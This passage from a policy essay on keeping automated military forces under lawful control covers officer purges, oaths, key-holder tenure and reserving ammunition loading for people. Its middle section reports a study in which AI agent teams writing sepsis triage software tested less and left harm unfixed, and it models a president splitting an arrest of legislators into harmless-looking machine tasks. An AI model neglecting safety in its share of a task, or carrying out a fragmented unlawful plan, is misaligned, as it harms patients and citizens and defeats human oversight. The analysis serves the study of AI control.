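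The army's chief of staff left in April 2026, and in October Hegseth removed the military's top planner, whose predecessor he had pushed out about a year earlier. *Hegseth fires top military planner* (Cook, 2026) also reports that he plans to cut a fifth of all generals and admirals by the start of 2027. In July, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs announced that he would retire nearly a year early for personal reasons, although other officials saw a pattern (Rutledge, 2026, *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*). In a letter that month, senators complained that Hegseth had reportedly struck officers from promotion lists after the selection boards had approved them (Office of Senator Booker, 2026).

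Presidents are entitled to choose their generals, and some of those who left had resigned or retired. The dismissals also don't show that ordinary soldiers have changed their minds about the law. Major General Sherman still objected to the MacArthur Park operation four months after the first dismissals. But military culture also includes what soldiers expect of each other. Davidson told Filan that American troops are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An officer who sees lawyers lose their jobs may keep his own principles and still conclude that nobody would support him if he refused an order.

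Much of the top of a very large organisation changed in less than two years, though the lower ranks probably changed more slowly. A president could replace most of the culture of a 60-person force in an afternoon, because it has hardly any lower ranks.

### The people who would remain

American officers and civilian officials swear to support and defend the Constitution. Enlisted soldiers also swear to obey the president, while suppliers' staff usually swear no oath. From 1934 German soldiers swore unconditional obedience to Hitler personally, and some officers later cited that oath as a reason for not joining plots against him. Because the wording matters, everyone who can command or alter an automated force should swear loyalty to the constitution and not to any person. The oath also needs legal backing, which would differ by job.

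| Who | Legal duty | Tenure | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | Refuse to sign orders outside the statute | Fixed term; only the body that chose them can remove them | May explain a refusal to the legislature and a court |
| Government engineers | Install only fully signed releases | An independent board reviews any dismissal after a refusal | A cleared contact on the legislature's staff |
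| Maintainers | Refuse to bypass a lock, and log any request to do so | No forced transfer for a year after a report | A confidential line to the inspectorate |
| Inspectors | Send every serious finding to the legislature | One long term, with no reappointment | Direct access to legislators |
| Suppliers' staff | Report hidden or unapproved changes | Reinstatement and back pay if the company retaliates | Nondisclosure agreements can't cover unlawful acts |

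Tenure is the hardest of these to secure. By law, a board of officers must recommend the top military lawyers, and the department must not interfere with the lawyers' independent advice (Defense One, 2026). Those rules didn't keep the lawyers in their jobs in 2025. At a lower level, an army reserve lawyer serving as an immigration judge lost that post after granting asylum at a high rate (Goodman, 2025, *Military lawyer swiftly fired after defying Trump deportation push*).

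An automated force could strengthen keyholders' tenure by having its machines accept a dismissed holder's key, and reject the successor's, until a court had confirmed the dismissal. A president would then gain nothing by firing a keyholder just before giving an unlawful order. But a corrupt or compromised holder might keep a working key for days, so a judge should be able to suspend the key within hours.

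Whistleblowers need to be able to report to someone the president can't dismiss. That rules out the DoD Inspector General, even though the Inspector General's office investigates complaints of retaliation. Secrecy makes reporting harder still for engineers, because the colleague or journalist they would naturally talk to may not have a security clearance.

### When every agent leaves the problem to another

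A group with no disloyal members can also miss a danger if each member leaves it to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by comparing single AI agents with teams that ran the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software couldn't both catch 95% of cases and stay within budget, so the researchers could see which goal the agents gave up.

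Each team had a manager and eight programmers with separate parts of the job. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams did only about 3 points worse on safety. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how teams will do on another.

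In the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between them, though the link was weaker in the news task. Reviewing one another's work and talking in a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it.

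The agents in these experiments were cooperative, all ran Claude models, and received no unlawful orders, so the experiments can't show how often armed machines would ignore such an order. They are relevant to a case where a president splits the arrest of legislators into harmless-looking jobs, since each machine might attend only to its own job even if it had enough information to recognize the overall plan. That strengthens the case for a separate legal reviewer. The reviewer should be able to halt the operation but not change other machines' software, because a plotter who took over a reviewer that could do so would control the force.

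Human key holders might behave the same way. Suppose a lone approver would examine 90% of orders properly, but each of five would examine only 40% because the others are there, and sign the rest unread. If everyone who examines a bad order refuses it, a three-of-five rule stops it only 32% of the time. The statute should therefore make one holder, in rotation, responsible for studying each order and briefing the others.

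### How many people to keep

A legislature could require people to do a minimum share of the force's work. Headcount is a poor measure of that share, because a force could meet a 5% quota with clerks. The legislature should instead reserve an essential task for people, such as loading ammunition. If 10,000 machines reload every two days and one armourer can load 20 a day, the force needs 250 armourers on duty. But a plotter who wants only 400 machines needs just ten armourers. The machines nearest the capital should therefore stay unloaded in peacetime, and the army should assign their armourers by lot from across the country.

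Keeping part of the force human would slow it and put more people in danger. Forethought expects competition between militaries to rush the adoption of autonomous systems, so the human share would probably shrink as soon as a rival fielded a force without one. Setting the share in statute would at least force the government to ask publicly to reduce it.

Full automation with strong safeguards would be faster and spare more soldiers' lives, and it could protect a country from its own mutinous generals. But it also depends most heavily on a few dozen people whom a government may be able to replace quickly. A small state facing a much larger neighbour might reasonably accept that risk for air defence and border defence, because those forces would be less useful for holding a capital if they were captured.

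The remaining policy is to keep a separate human force as a counterweight. De Bruin's evidence suggests that this could help defeat a coup, while Powell's suggests that it could make civil war more likely. Infantry would probably lose an open battle against the machines, so it would be most useful before any battle began, guarding the depots that hold the machines' ammunition and spare parts. It would need a commander outside the automated force's chain of command, because otherwise a single order could open the depots.

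A human force could also preserve the culture that automation would remove. It could recruit from the whole country, train people over full careers, and send them to the automated force on two-year postings as armourers, maintainers and inspectors' technicians. They would arrive with habits and friendships that its commander hadn't chosen, and would have a career to return to after refusing an order. For an established democracy that can accept some loss of speed, combining this human force with human control of ammunition looks safer than full automation. The argument is based on human armies, and it would be weaker if a government could purge the human force as easily as the people who hold the keys.
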